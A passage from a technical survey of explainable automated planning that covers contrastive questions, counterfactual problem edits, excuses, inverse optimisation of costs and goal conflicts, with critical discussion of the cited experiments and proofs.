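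A plan is perfectly justified if no group of its actions can be removed without making the plan invalid. The plan with Tom's useless loading has 15 actions, which form 2¹⁵ − 1 = 32,767 possible groups. Finding a redundant group wouldn't rule out a better plan. Krarup and colleagues expect that the system would have to forbid one of the group's actions, plan again and repeat, until it found a perfectly justified use for the user's action or had tried every possibility.

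Sometimes the foil is about causes, as in "why did you use A rather than B to achieve P?" Here B must contribute to P and A must not, but A may still be needed for something else, so forbidding A altogether would go further than the user asked. PDDL has no direct way to state such a constraint, and Krarup and colleagues expect that a suitable language would have to draw on temporal logic, which can describe what happens over a whole sequence of states.

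The follow-up question is the most promising of these repairs, since the user's action may serve an unstated goal. But the user has to notice that the alternative plan doesn't achieve what they wanted, which is easy with 15 actions and much harder with several hundred.

### How long the answers take

A constraint can make a problem harder to solve by removing solutions, or easier by closing off unpromising parts of the search. Krarup and colleagues measured the effect on 12 competition problems: four about scheduling a space station crew, four about stacking crates at depots and four about running elevators. For each problem, they generated ten random questions of each of seven types, which gave 840 restricted problems. The planner had three minutes for each, or six for the slowest depot problem.

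It failed to solve 86 of them in time, about one in ten:

| Constraint | Unsolved, out of 120 |
|---|---|
| Forbid an action | 30 |
| Confine an action to a time window | 18 |
| Force an action within a time window | 13 |
| Move an action earlier or later | 11 |
| Reverse the order of two actions | 9 |
| Force an action | 5 |
| Replace an action in a given state | 0 |

Replacing an action was easiest because it fixes the first part of the plan and leaves a smaller problem. Forbidding an action was hardest, and 20 of the 30 failures came from two small crew problems in which no such question was answered. One of these problems had a plan with only 12 actions, and Krarup and colleagues suggest that some of them may have been indispensable. These failures matter because forbidding an action is how the method answers "why is this action in the plan?", by far the most common type of question in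 their earlier study of 168 questions.

When the planner found a plan, the median increase in planning time was below four seconds for every problem. Individual results varied far more on the slowest depot problem, which originally took 245.06 seconds. One constraint added 117.4 seconds to that time, and another reduced it to 0.04 seconds.

Krarup and colleagues also conclude that the effect doesn't grow with the difficulty of the problem, because they tested the easy and hard problems and found them "statistically equal with p < 0.05". Such a test can't establish equality, and a p-value below 0.05 would normally be evidence of a difference. The medians are better evidence, although they leave out the questions that the planner failed to answer.

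A second experiment added up to 12 random constraints, one at a time, to each of 30 problems and gave the planner five minutes for each attempt. The planner could still solve 20 of the problems with all 12 constraints. For three of the others, it could handle no more than two or four constraints, fewer than the roughly five questions that users of the full system asked on average in a later study. Failures usually came from a single difficult constraint rather than a gradual build-up, so a user who gets no answer may do better to withdraw the latest request than to start again.

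The measured difference between two plans also depends on how good the planner is. In one warehouse example, the user asks why Tom sets up shelf 1 at 8.001 rather than at least 8 time units later. The alternative plan takes about 7.5 units longer, but Tom starts the setup at 17.000 even though the constraint allowed him to start at 16.001. Jerry can't reach the shelf until Tom leaves, so about one unit of the delay comes from the planner rather than the user's request.

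### A trial with 20 users

Krarup and colleagues tested the whole system on 20 volunteers, mostly students, engineers, software developers and researchers. The participants imagined working in the warehouse and questioned the original plan until they felt they understood it or no longer found the system useful. Ten used the full interface, which highlighted the differences between plans and their costs. The other ten saw the original and alternative plans side by side without highlighting.

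| | Full interface | No highlighting |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of questions | 5.1 | 3.7 |
| Average time (minutes) | 24.2 | 21.1 |
| Median satisfaction, out of 5 | 4 | 3 |

The researchers report a significant difference in satisfaction, with t = 5.57 and p ≈ 0.0000001. For 20 people, that value of t would give a p-value of about 0.00003. The reported p-value fits a test with roughly 160 independent observations, so the researchers probably counted each questionnaire answer as a separate observation. Answers from the same person tend to be similar, so the evidence is weaker than the reported p-value suggests.

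Both groups in the trial received alternative plans, so the results show that people like having the differences pointed out, but not whether restricting the problem explains a plan better than another method would. The trial also measured participants' satisfaction, not their understanding. Krarup and colleagues write that users converged quickly on the plans they wanted, but did not record what participants wanted or why they stopped.

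Several participants found it useful to see how a change affected the plan, but they also expected the system to give reasons, such as the rules behind the plan or an argument for one option over another. The method doesn't give these reasons. The interface shows that forbidding Tom's last move makes the plan longer, but users have to work out for themselves that Tom is in Jerry's way.

### When the planner finds no plan

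If the planner fails to find an alternative, Krarup and colleagues' system reports this and leaves the interpretation to the user. The user could easily conclude that the request is impossible, and sometimes it is. For example, no plan exists if the user insists that Jerry unload p2 at shelf 1 between 11 and 13. Jerry needs at least 12 time units to get there from shelf 3 and another 2 to load a pallet on the way, so he can't start unloading before 14.

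In other cases the planner may just have run out of time. Krarup and colleagues discarded any random question that provably had no answer, so none of the 86 problems the planner failed to solve had been proven unsolvable, and some may well have solutions.

A restricted problem can also be unsolvable even when the user's underlying wish is achievable. In the later version of the warehouse, a user asks why Tom sets up shelf 6 rather than load p2. The system keeps the plan up to that point, when Jerry has already picked up p1. If Tom now picks up p2, both robots are loaded and no shelf is ready. Neither robot can set one up while loaded, so they can never unload, and the restricted problem has no solution. Yet Tom can deliver p2 if he sets up the shelves first, as he does in the plan with cost 23.502. The restriction rules out that plan because it fixes when Tom must load p2.

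In the doctoral thesis *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems*, Sarwar answers contrastive questions about hybrid systems, which combine discrete actions, such as switching on a pump, with continuous change, such as the resulting rise in water level. Sarwar builds a new model from the question and plans again. The questions include whether an action could occur fewer times and whether the plan could be shorter. For some of them, the software tightens a limit on the plan by bisection, planning again at each step to find the best alternative. Sarwar also looks for a way to tell whether a problem is impossible or the search merely failed.

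Failed searches are a particular problem for bisection. If the planner fails to find a plan at a length limit of 30 although one of that length exists, bisection will then search only for longer plans. As with other numeric problems, no algorithm can settle every case, so a failure alone doesn't show whether no plan exists or the planner missed one.

Sarwar therefore uses bounded reachability analysis to check only whether some sequence of at most k steps leads from the initial state to the goal. If none does, no planner can find a plan within that limit. Because exact calculations with continuous change are often infeasible, the analysis allows small numerical deviations, set to 0.01 in the thesis's experiments. If the goal can't be reached within k steps even in this slightly relaxed problem, it can't be in the original either. If it can be reached in the relaxed problem, the result is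 inconclusive.

The proof holds only up to its bound. The original warehouse plan has 13 actions, so an analysis limited to 12 steps would miss it. Jerry's delivery between 11 and 13 is easier to settle, because only events before 13 matter. A deadline in the user's request can therefore turn a bounded proof into a complete answer, but a request such as "never use this action" sets no natural bound.

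A proof that no plan exists also doesn't explain why. The thesis proposes separate methods for that, one of which identifies waypoints that any solution would have to pass through and uses them to split the unsolvable problem into smaller parts. The user can then see which part fails.

### Wishes that the original problem rules out

A user may still think a request is reasonable after seeing proof that it is impossible. Suppose the dispatcher wants a reserve truck and also wants both deliveries done by 62, as in the original plan. If t2 stays at A, t1 has to do all the driving, which takes 60 time units. Boarding and the final unloading take at least another 20, so no plan can finish before 80. If no plan for the original problem has the property the user wants, adding constraints won't produce one. The dispatcher would need a third truck, a shorter road or a later deadline.

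The model could also be wrong. Perhaps the warehouse has new robots that can set up a shelf while holding a pallet, and the user who asked for Tom to load p2 first knows this. Krarup and colleagues note that a user can in effect add a precondition to an action by forbidding the action in states where some condition fails. But restricting the problem can't remove a precondition. Whatever time or order the user requests for loading the pallet, every plan will still obey the rule that a robot needs free hands to set up a shelf. Getting the plan this user has in mind requires deleting that rule, which loosens the original problem.

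## The smallest change to a planning problem

Deleting the rule about free hands is only one way to allow a plan in which Tom loads p2 first. The shelves could also be ready from the start, or the warehouse could have a third robot with free hands. Researchers usually look for the change that alters the original problem least, which makes finding an explanation an optimisation problem:

minimise d(P, P′), where permitted edits lead from P to P′ and P′ has property ψ.

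P is the original problem and P′ is the changed one. Someone must choose the permitted edits, the distance d and the property ψ, but a user's question normally specifies only ψ.

In *Counterfactual Reasoning in Automated Planning*, Pozanco, Borrajo and Veloso (2026) survey work on editing the objects, actions, initial state or goals of a planning problem. They find very few systems that combine even two of these kinds of edit, and most methods offer no way to compare, say, adding an action with weakening a goal. These edits change the planner's own problem, unlike the corrections in model reconciliation, which change the user's beliefs.

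### Excuses for unsolvable problems

Göbelbecker, Keller and colleagues (2010) wrote *Coming Up with Good Excuses* while working with a household robot whose sensors often failed. If the camera missed an object on the table, the robot could not plan any task involving that object and could report only failure. They wanted the robot to offer an excuse, a small change to the problem that would make a plan possible, such as the kitchen door being unlocked.

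They permit changes to the initial state, including new objects, but not to any fact that could contribute to the goal. Without this ban, the easiest excuse would be to change the initial state so that the table is already tidy. They also rule out dropping goals, which people wouldn't normally accept as an explanation, and they don't change the actions because there are far more ways to change those.

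In the main example, a robot in room 0 has to reach room 1. The doors to rooms 1 and 2 are locked, the key to room 1 is in room 2, and the key to room 2 is in room 1. Unlocking either door would make the problem solvable, and so would moving either key to room 0. Each is a single change, so we can't choose between them by counting changes.

Göbelbecker and colleagues therefore set three standards. An excuse is acceptable if every part of it is needed, so moving both keys is not acceptable. An acceptable excuse is good if no other excuse would let the robot make the same change itself. "Door 1 is unlocked" is not good, because the robot could unlock the door if the key were in room 0. A perfect excuse is a good one with the lowest total weight, where each fact has its own weight.

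Tracing excuses back usually ends at a fact that no action can change, such as a missing key, but it can also go in a circle. For example, the robot could unlock door 2 if it had key 2, and it could eventually fetch key 2 if door 2 were unlocked. Göbelbecker and colleagues treat the excuses in such a circle as equally good. Tracing back can also lead to an excuse that is a larger change but a better explanation.

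An ordinary planner can find excuses if each permitted edit to the problem becomes an action that is available only before the plan proper begins. Edits have a much higher action cost than normal actions, so the planner minimizes edits even if the plan then needs more steps. The edits at the start of an optimal plan are an acceptable excuse.

To test this, Göbelbecker and colleagues damaged 17 competition problems by deleting facts or objects in four rounds, which gave 68 problems to repair. Changing a value cost 1, and filling in a missing one cost 0.5. Within 30 minutes, a fast search without guarantees found an excuse for 60 of the problems, whereas a search for the lowest-cost excuse finished on only 29. In 8 of those 29 cases, the fast search had found an excuse that cost more than necessary, and on one rover problem its excuse cost 5 when 2 would have been enough. The experiments measured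 only time and cost, so they don't show how often an excuse pointed to what the researchers had deleted.

### Some plan or every plan

An excuse only has to make the problem solvable. Gigante and colleagues let the user ask for more by writing ψ as a formula about the states a plan passes through. The language they use, LTLf, adds operators such as "next", "eventually", "always" and "until" to ordinary logic, so it can express a wish like "t2 is always at A".

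Their definitions start from a list of pairs of problems that are one permitted edit apart. The distance Δ(P′) is the smallest number of these edits needed to turn P into P′.

- An **existential counterfactual scenario** is a problem P′ with the smallest Δ(P′) for which at least one valid plan satisfies ψ.
- A **universal counterfactual scenario** is a problem P′ with the smallest Δ(P′) that has at least one valid plan and for which every valid plan satisfies ψ.

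An existential scenario shows users how a plan they like could become possible, while a universal scenario shows how to get the property ψ whichever plan the planner returns. If the original problem already has a suitable plan, the existential scenario is the original problem, unedited, and restricting the problem is enough to find that plan. The universal scenario can't be the original problem if the user is looking at a plan that violates ψ.

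Gigante and colleagues study three classes of edit:

| Part of the problem | What one edit does |
|---|---|
| Initial state | Changes the truth value of one fact |
| Goal | Adds or removes one state that counts as success |
| Action preconditions | Adds or removes one state in which a particular action is allowed |

Gigante and colleagues count complete states because goals and preconditions can be arbitrary formulas, and a small change in how a formula is written can greatly change its meaning.

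They exclude edits to the effects of actions, because a change such as driving without using any fuel would rarely be realistic, and other edits would let the first action achieve the goal immediately. Pozanco, Totis and colleagues (2026), in *Planning Task Shielding*, do permit such edits. They look for the fewest changes to a set of actions that make an unwanted state unreachable. In their example of an approval workflow, an application can end up both approved and escalated. One edit prevents this by requiring the client to be safe before direct approval. Another, equally small, removes "escalated" from the effects of the escalation step, which defeats the step's purpose. They acknowledge that the best repair depends on the domain.

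### How hard the search is

The complexity results concern a yes-or-no version of the problem: given a number K, is there a counterfactual scenario with at most K edits?

| | Initial state | Goal | Preconditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some plan satisfies ψ | PSPACE-complete | PSPACE-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| Every plan satisfies ψ | PSPACE-complete | PSPACE-complete | In NEXP^NP |

A problem is in PSPACE if a program can solve it using memory that grows polynomially with the size of the input, however long it takes. Deciding whether a classical planning problem has a plan is PSPACE-complete, which means it is among the hardest problems in PSPACE. A problem is in NEXP^NP if a program can solve it by guessing an exponentially long answer and checking it with the help of a solver for logical formulas.

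All six cases are at least as hard as planning, because when ψ is always true and K is zero, the question becomes whether the original problem has a plan.

For the upper bounds, Gigante and colleagues mostly use a known translation of planning problems into LTLf. This reduces the question of whether some plan satisfies ψ to whether a formula is satisfiable, which can be checked in polynomial memory. For changes to the initial state, the procedure tests every state within K edits of the original, reusing the same memory each time. For an existential change of goal, it ignores the original goal, looks for any executable sequence of actions that satisfies ψ, and makes the final state of that sequence a goal.

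The universal change of goal is harder. Every goal state that a plan violating ψ can reach must be removed, so the procedure counts these states and returns no if there are more than K. Otherwise it checks that a plan satisfying ψ exists. The check as printed is insufficient, because this plan may end in a state that the procedure has removed, or in one that plans violating ψ can also reach. The procedure should instead look for a final state that only plans satisfying ψ can reach. It can do this one state at a time in polynomial memory, so the result in the table still holds.

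No such state exists for some wishes, such as keeping t2 in reserve, because a plan that sends t2 out and brings it back can end in the same state as one that leaves it at A.

For an existential change of preconditions, every action gets a copy with no preconditions and a cost of 1. The procedure looks for a plan that satisfies ψ and uses as few copies as possible, counting each use as an edit. This is correct only if plans never return to an earlier state, which Gigante and colleagues assume throughout. The assumption is harmless when only the goal matters, but a user might ask for a round trip that ends where it began. If the plan then used the same copy twice in the same state, the procedure would count one edit as two.

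For a universal change of preconditions, one procedure guesses a set of edits, then checks that the new problem has a plan and that no plan violates ψ. Nobody has shown that this much computation is necessary, since the only known lower bound is the one for planning.

Gigante and colleagues take these results as a sign that counterfactual scenarios are practical. But PSPACE limits memory rather than time, and their procedures, which they did not implement, may have to test exponentially many states. Göbelbecker and colleagues had already proved that finding an excuse is in the same complexity class as planning, as long as the number of new objects is limited. Even so, on one of their delivery problems, the fast search took about a second and the search for an optimal repair took almost 20 minutes.

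### A driver in two places

Gigante and colleagues illustrate their definitions with a food delivery problem. A truck, some meat and some coffee beans are at a depot. The meat has to go to a butchery and the coffee beans to a coffee shop. The driver is at the coffee shop and can't walk, so no plan solves the problem. In the existential scenario they suggest, the driver starts at the depot.

In their notation, each possible location of the driver is a separate fact. Moving the driver makes "driver at the coffee shop" false and "driver at the depot" true, which takes two edits. But one edit is enough if the driver may be in both places at once. The truck can then leave the depot and make both deliveries. By the definition, the two-edit version isn't a counterfactual scenario, because a smaller change has the same property. Making both goal facts true at the start also takes only two edits and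 leaves nothing to deliver.

Gigante and colleagues add plausibility constraints to exclude changes that make no sense. A constraint on the initial state, such as "no object is in two places", becomes part of ψ. Similar formulas can constrain the final state or the states in which an action takes place. Since ψ could already be any LTLf formula, the complexity results don't change. However, someone still has to write the constraints, and if they overlook an implausible change, it may be the smallest one.

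Göbelbecker and colleagues avoid this problem by storing an object's location as a single value. The driver can't be in two places because the value can't be both "depot" and "coffee shop". Moving the driver also takes one edit instead of two, so the distance between the same two situations depends on how the modeller represents them.

Even with the constraint, two edits could move the truck to the coffee shop instead, and the driver could then go back to the depot for the goods. A manager would probably find it easier to send the driver to the depot by taxi. Giving different facts different weights could represent this. *Investigating the Applications of Model Reasoning for Human-Aware AI Systems* (Caglar, 2025) explores whether language models can identify the more likely edits when many would serve the same purpose.

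### Counting goals one state at a time

An existential change of goal never takes more than one edit, because the final state of any executable sequence of actions that satisfies ψ can be made a goal. Suppose the user wants a plan in which the truck never leaves the depot. Doing nothing satisfies this wish, so the smallest change is to make the initial state a goal, even though neither delivery has been made. A plan that delivered the meat but not the coffee would also be one edit away.

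Such an explanation does show that the actions allow what the user wants and that the goal rules it out. But the distance is the same whether the user would have to give up one delivery or both, so it doesn't measure the size of the sacrifice. The survey by Pozanco and colleagues describes a richer measure for replacing goals while a plan is under way. It weighs the distance between the old and new goals, how well the new goal fits the actions already taken, and the cost of reaching it. With this measure, a truck short of fuel might unload both its packages at a point between their destinations.

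Requiring something extra at the end produces the opposite problem. In another of Gigante and colleagues' examples, the driver starts at the depot and the user wants every plan to end with the truck back there. They suggest adding "truck at the depot" to the goal. The problem has 20 facts if it includes 12 for the possible locations of the four objects, 2 for whether each of the two goods is in the truck, and 6 for the possible one-way roads between the three places. The original goal fixes two of these facts, so 2¹⁸ = 262,144 states satisfy it. The extra condition rules out half of those states, which takes 131,072 edits.

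If a problem has n facts and the goal fixes g of them, adding one more condition to the goal removes 2ⁿ⁻ᵍ⁻¹ goal states. Every fact the modeller adds to the problem doubles this number, even a fact about a road in another town.

Nearly all the removed states are impossible, such as those with the truck in three places at once. With both deliveries made, the truck and driver can finish in only three states: together at the butchery, at the coffee shop or at the depot. Removing the first two as goal states takes two edits and leaves the same valid plans as the stronger goal. The change that Gigante and colleagues suggest is therefore not the smallest under their own measure. The smallest change only forbids two particular final states, so it would be of little use on a day with different roads or more goods.

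The same is true of preconditions. Suppose the user wants the truck to drive straight from the coffee shop to the butchery, although no road connects them. Gigante and colleagues suggest dropping the requirement for a road. (Their formula for this wish also makes the truck leave in the step after it arrives, which gives it no time to unload the coffee.) Dropping the requirement also takes 131,072 edits, but allowing the drive only in the one state where the plan needs it takes one. The warehouse user's plan also needs only one exception. If one robot may set up one shelf while holding its pallet, it can put the pallet down there and set up the other shelf with its hands free. But the user meant that the new robots can always set up a shelf while holding a pallet.

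| Change to the food delivery | Edits as Gigante and colleagues count them | Edits if each location and each written condition counts as one item |
|---|---|---|
| The driver starts at the depot and the coffee shop | 1 | Not possible |
| The driver starts at the depot | 2 | 1 |
| The goal also requires the truck to be at the depot | 131,072 | 1 |
| The goal excludes two exact final states | 2 | Not possible as a list of required facts |

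Counting written conditions is closer to how people describe a change, but the count depends on which facts the modeller chose to include. If the model had no fact for the truck's location, expressing the same wish would require adding one, along with new effects for every drive action.

The choice of measure matters even more when several kinds of edit are combined. If an edit to a goal counted the same as an edit to the initial state, any unsolvable problem could be "solved" with a single edit that declares the initial state a goal, and there would never be a reason to move the driver. Some kinds of edit therefore have to be forbidden or given more weight. *Towards providing explanations for robot motion planning*, by Brandão, Canal and colleagues, uses a weighted score that balances the cost of a movement, the number of constraints it keeps and its distance from the target. When a robot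 couldn't reach a water tap, the system's explanation was that the robot would succeed if it could ignore a speed limit and stop 0.15 metres from the target. With other weights, the explanation might have kept the speed limit and had the robot stop further away.

### Making the user's route the cheapest

So far, ψ has concerned which plans are valid. A user may instead propose a valid plan and ask why it isn't optimal. The smallest change is then the smallest adjustment to the costs that would make that plan optimal. Finding it is called inverse optimisation, because it starts from a solution and works back to the costs.

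Brandão, Coles and Magazzeni (2021), in *Explaining Path Plan Optimality*, apply the idea to maps for robots and computer games. Each map consists of small polygons of easy or hard terrain, which in their main tests cost 1 and 8 per metre. The user draws the route they expected, and the system finds the fewest polygons whose terrain would have to change for that route to be the cheapest. Their faster method works like this:

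1. Find the cheapest route on the original map and put it on a list of competitors.
2. Find the fewest terrain changes that make the user's route at least as cheap as every competitor on the list.
3. Find the cheapest route on the changed map.
4. Stop if this is the user's route. Otherwise add it to the list and return to step 2.

The list usually stays short, so the method avoids comparing the user's route with every possible alternative. On a university campus map with 4,935 points, it took 1.6 seconds to find an explanation that changed 37 polygons. A general search through changed maps, of the kind used for model reconciliation, took about 49 minutes to find an explanation with 14 polygons, which this method found in half a second.

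Those 14 polygons made up two staircases. A person would probably call this two changes, but the measure counts however many polygons the software happened to divide the stairs into. The explanation with 37 polygons was one of 22 equally small ones. Some questions have no answer, because a long enough detour is still the worse route even if all of it crosses easy terrain.

In a study of 19 people with planning experience, participants guessed which of two routes was faster and then saw the answer with an explanation. The median participant guessed 80% correctly when shown one smallest explanation per question, and about 65% when shown either only the costs of the two routes or all the equally small explanations. Only 12 or 13 people saw each kind, so the differences may be due to chance. Alsheeb and Brandão (2023) later extended the approach to road networks, where the changes involve closures,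 one-way streets, speed limits and congestion.

When costs can take any value, the explanation depends on how the changes are added up. In a made-up example, two routes share no roads. The planner's route has two roads that cost 4 and 6, and the user's has two that cost 5 and 7. The user's route costs 2 more in total, and it only has to tie with the planner's route to be optimal.

| Change | Planner's route | User's route | Sum of absolute changes | Sum of squares |
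|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 + 6 = 10 | 5 + 7 = 12 | 0 | 0 |
| One of the user's roads costs 2 less | 4 + 6 = 10 | 3 + 7 = 10 | 2 | 4 |
| One of the planner's roads costs 2 more | 6 + 6 = 12 | 5 + 7 = 12 | 2 | 4 |
| All four costs change by 0.5 | 4.5 + 6.5 = 11 | 4.5 + 6.5 = 11 | 2 | 1 |

Each unit of change closes the gap by at most one unit, so the sum of absolute changes can't be less than 2. All three changes achieve this minimum, as do many mixtures of them. The sum of squares grows faster as individual changes get larger, so it is smallest only when the change is spread evenly over the four roads. Minimising absolute changes therefore allows the explanation "your route would be optimal if its first road cost 3 instead of 5", while minimising squares means the explanation has to be that every cost is slightly wrong.

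In *Inverse optimization problems with multiple weight functions*, Bérczi, Mendoza-Cadena and Varga (2022) present a general version of this result, which they credit to Hajdu. If no closed loop has a negative total cost, the smallest sum of absolute changes equals the difference in cost between the user's route and the lowest-cost one. All the changes can always be made on the user's own route. If routes share roads, the choice of which roads to change matters, because lowering the cost of a shared road also lowers the cost of the other routes that use it. Bérczi and colleagues show that the result fails for some other measures of change. Burton and Toint, whom they describe as the first to study such problems as optimisation, used squared changes.

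### When a changed cost is a missing preference

If the user's first road should cost 3 instead of 5, the planner may have had the wrong figure, or the user may prefer that road. Morales, Pozanco and colleagues (2024), in *On Learning Action Costs from Input Plans*, mention both possibilities for a navigation tool. The routes drivers take could improve its estimates of driving times and also show which roads people prefer.

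A measurement can help show whether a cost adjustment corrects an error in the model or reflects a missing preference, which the user's choice of route alone can't show. Suppose the costs are minutes and the road is measured to take 5. If the user knows this and still wants the slower route, the adjustment no longer describes the road and can be read as an un-modelled preference. It also gives a lower bound on the preference's strength, since the user accepts a delay of 2 minutes and might have accepted 10. If the costs only ever expressed how much somebody disliked each action, there is no figure to check, and the change describes a preference from the start.

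The smallest change could reflect different preferences. A lower cost on the user's route suggests that the user likes one of its roads, while a higher cost on the planner's route suggests that they want to avoid one of the roads on it. A person is unlikely to have a preference that matches four changes of half a minute each. A planner could narrow down the possibilities by asking about another trip that uses only one of the four roads.

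Costs also belong to single actions, so they are poorly suited to preferences about a whole plan. A high enough cost for driving t2 out of A would keep t2 in reserve whenever t1 could make the deliveries alone. But if t2 left A twice, the cost would be counted twice, even though t2 was no longer in reserve after the first departure.

Several plans from the same user reveal more than one, and they can also show that no set of costs explains the user's choices. Morales and colleagues look for costs that make as many of the user's plans as possible optimal. Among these, they choose the costs with the smallest sum of absolute changes from the original ones. In one of their examples, a user travels from A to B by way of C, and on another occasion from A to C by way of B. If both plans were optimal, the costs would have to satisfy

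c(AC) + c(CB) ≤ c(AB) and c(AB) + c(BC) ≤ c(AC).

Adding the two inequalities gives c(CB) + c(BC) ≤ 0, which is impossible because every action costs at least 1. Someone who insists on both plans must care about something other than the cost of individual roads, such as visiting all three places.

Morales and colleagues also point out that no costs can make a plan optimal if it contains an unnecessary action, because removing the action would always lower the total cost. One example is the plan in which Tom sets up shelf 4 and nobody uses it. If the metric were the total cost of the actions, making this plan optimal would require a new goal rather than new costs.

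## What it costs to satisfy a missing preference

Satisfying a new goal or preference often means giving up something else. A dispatcher who has added the reserve truck to the planning problem still has to decide whether the truck is worth what they would lose.

### What the user has to give up

*Explaining Goal Conflicts in Oversubscription Planning* (Eifler, 2025) studies problems with more goals than any one plan can achieve. In the main example, a Mars rover has six images and samples to collect but too little energy for all of them. A user looks at a plan and asks "Why is Q not achieved?", where Q is one or more preferences that the plan leaves out. The answer has the form "To satisfy Q you have to forgo A", where A is something the plan achieves. A scientist who asks why the rover doesn't photograph the icy area learns that this would mean giving up the soil sample from the rock.

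Eifler's answer holds for every plan the problem allows. Restricting the problem and showing one alternative plan gives a weaker answer. That plan might leave out the rock sample for reasons unrelated to the ice, perhaps because the planner found it first.

These answers come from goal conflicts, which Eifler defines as minimal unsolvable goal subsets. Suppose a problem has some goals that every plan must meet, as well as a set of preferences. A group G of these preferences is a minimal unsolvable goal subset if

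- no plan meets the required goals and satisfies everything in G, and
- for every smaller group taken from G, some plan does.

Dropping any one member therefore resolves the conflict.

To answer a question, let T be the set of preferences that the current plan satisfies. The system takes every conflict made up entirely of preferences in Q or T, and removes Q from it:

A(Q) = min⊆ {G ∖ Q : G is a goal conflict and G ⊆ Q ∪ T}.

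The symbol min⊆ means that the system discards any set that contains another set in the collection. The user has to forgo at least one preference from each set that remains. If one of these sets is empty, no plan can satisfy Q, whatever the user gives up. If the collection contains no sets, the user can have Q without giving anything up.

When a preference was missing from the planning problem, it is quite possible that the planner could satisfy it without giving up anything else. Eifler points out that a plan only has to satisfy what the user has insisted on, and anything else it achieves is a coincidence or a side effect. A plan can therefore fail to satisfy a preference just because nobody included it in the problem.

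### Three preferences, any two of them compatible

In one version of the delivery problem, both packages must arrive eventually, and the dispatcher has three preferences: t2 stays at A throughout, p1 reaches B by time 62, and p2 reaches C by time 62.

The original plan meets both deadlines by using both trucks. If t2 stays at A, t1 can deliver either package by time 62 and then come back for the other, but it can't meet both deadlines because the two deliveries take it at least 80 time units. The only goal conflict contains all three preferences. Any two of them are compatible, so checking them in pairs would reveal no problem.

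A conflict between n preferences yields 2ⁿ − 1 explanations, one for each way of choosing Q from it. Here there are seven:

| The user asks for | The plan already satisfies | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| t2 in reserve | Both deadlines | Forgo one of the deadlines |
| p1 by 62 | t2 in reserve, p2 by 62 | Forgo the reserve or p2's deadline |
| p2 by 62 | t2 in reserve, p1 by 62 | Forgo the reserve or p1's deadline |
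| t2 in reserve and p1 by 62 | p2 by 62 | Forgo p2's deadline |
| t2 in reserve and p2 by 62 | p1 by 62 | Forgo p1's deadline |
| Both deadlines | t2 in reserve | Forgo the reserve |
| All three | None of them | Impossible |

The top row shows the dispatcher's original question. The answer leaves the choice of deadline open because the problem contains no information about which package matters more. If the current plan met only p1's deadline, the reserve truck would not cause any additional late deliveries, because p2 was already going to be late.

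The dispatcher might also ask why the three preferences conflict. Eifler answers such questions by looking for the least a limit must be loosened to remove the conflict. The rover can't both photograph the ice and sample the rock with 8 units of energy, but it can with 9 if the scientists give up the other four items. For the delivery, moving both deadlines to 104 would be enough, because t1 can deliver both packages by then. As with other changes to a planning problem, someone first has to decide which limits the system may loosen.

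### Finding every conflict

Eifler's system can compute all the conflicts before the user asks anything, so it can answer immediately. One method tests groups of preferences to see whether a plan can satisfy them together. A plan that satisfies a group also satisfies every smaller group within it, so the method can skip some tests. The search can start with all the preferences and remove them one at a time, or start with none and add them. In the delivery example, starting with none takes eight tests. Starting with all three takes four, because the full group fails, the three pairs succeed, and the search can then stop.

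With n preferences there are 2ⁿ groups, and testing a single group is as hard as planning. The list of conflicts can also be very long. If there were 20 preferences, and any nine were compatible but no ten were, there would be 184,756 conflicts.

The tests all use the same actions and states, so the system doesn't have to start each search from scratch. It can build a compact description of every state the planner can reach within the cost limit, then check each group against it.

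The other main method explores the states once and records the largest groups of preferences that they satisfy. It abandons a state when an estimate shows that it can't lead to anything new. The conflicts are then the smallest groups that contain, for each recorded group, at least one preference that group lacks. In the delivery example, the recorded groups are the three pairs. Each pair lacks a different preference, so the conflict must contain all three preferences.

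Eifler tested the methods on 1,443 competition problems, treating every goal as a preference and limiting each computation to 30 minutes and 4 GB of memory. To create conflicts, Eifler capped the cost of a plan at a fraction of the best known cost for achieving all the goals.

| Cap on plan cost | Problems with all conflicts found | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 25% of the best known cost | 1,119 | 78% |
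| 50% | 880 | 61% |
| 75% | 719 | 50% |

These are the results of the best configuration at each cap. Under the two looser caps, testing groups worked better for problems with up to about 15 goals, and exploring the states once worked better for problems with more. Among problems solved under all three caps, about half had six conflicts or fewer, but one had 74,613, which may be feasible to compute in advance but is too many for anyone to read.

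Eifler also ran an online study with 100 crowdworkers in each of three planning domains, comparing people with and without access to the explanations. Participants had to find goals that a single plan could achieve and that scored as high as possible on a preference metric the researchers supplied. The explanations helped people identify better trade-offs. This is stronger evidence than a satisfaction rating because it concerns the choices people made. But the participants didn't have to work out what they wanted, so the study doesn't show whether conflicts help people discover or settle their own preferences.

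### Why the alternative plan is worse

A user who has seen an alternative plan knows what it costs but may not know why its cost differs from the original plan's. In *Explaining Plan Quality Differences*, Krarup, Coles and colleagues (2024) look for the reason by loosening the original problem and the restricted problem in the same way until their plans cost about the same. Whatever they had to loosen is a cause of the difference.

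In their example, one driver has to take meat to a butcher and cereals to another address, using either an ordinary truck, T1, or a refrigerated one, T2. The depot is 20 minutes from the butcher and 10 from the other address, and those two places are 15 minutes apart. Meat spoils after 22 minutes without refrigeration. The best plan uses T2 and delivers the cereals first, which takes 10 + 15 = 25 minutes. If the user insists on T1, the driver has to deliver the meat first, which takes 20 + 15 = 35 minutes. If meat didn't spoil, T1 could also make both deliveries in 25 minutes, so spoilage explains the extra 10.

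The system can delete a fact throughout the model, delete a precondition, let an action take any length of time, or let a timed event such as spoiling happen at any moment. Each change keeps all existing plans valid and may allow new ones. The search tries single changes before combinations.

Two measures, set out in Krarup, Coles and colleagues (2026), in *How Humans Explain the Difference in the Quality of Plans*, help to choose between possible explanations. Let M(π) and M(πᶜ) be the costs of the plans for the original and restricted problems, and M(π_α) and M(πᶜ_α) their costs after a change α. Then

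convergence = 1 − |M(π_α) − M(πᶜ_α)| / |M(π) − M(πᶜ)|,

perturbation = |M(π) − M(π_α)| / M(π).

Convergence is the share of the cost difference that the change removes, and perturbation is the relative change in the original plan's cost. If meat doesn't spoil, both plans take 25 minutes, so convergence is 1 and perturbation is 0. If driving takes no time, both plans take roughly 0 minutes. Convergence is again 1, but perturbation is about 1 because this change removes the delivery problem along with the cost difference.

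A change can do well on both measures and still make a poor explanation. In the 2024 experiments, the first of the best-scoring explanations for this delivery was a single change, deleting the fact that records which truck the goods are in. T2 could then stay at the depot and refrigerate meat that T1 was carrying across town, and the original plan still took 25 minutes. The search tried 585 combinations of changes, and 489 of them brought the costs close enough together. Eight tied for best on the two measures, including the sensible explanation about spoiling.

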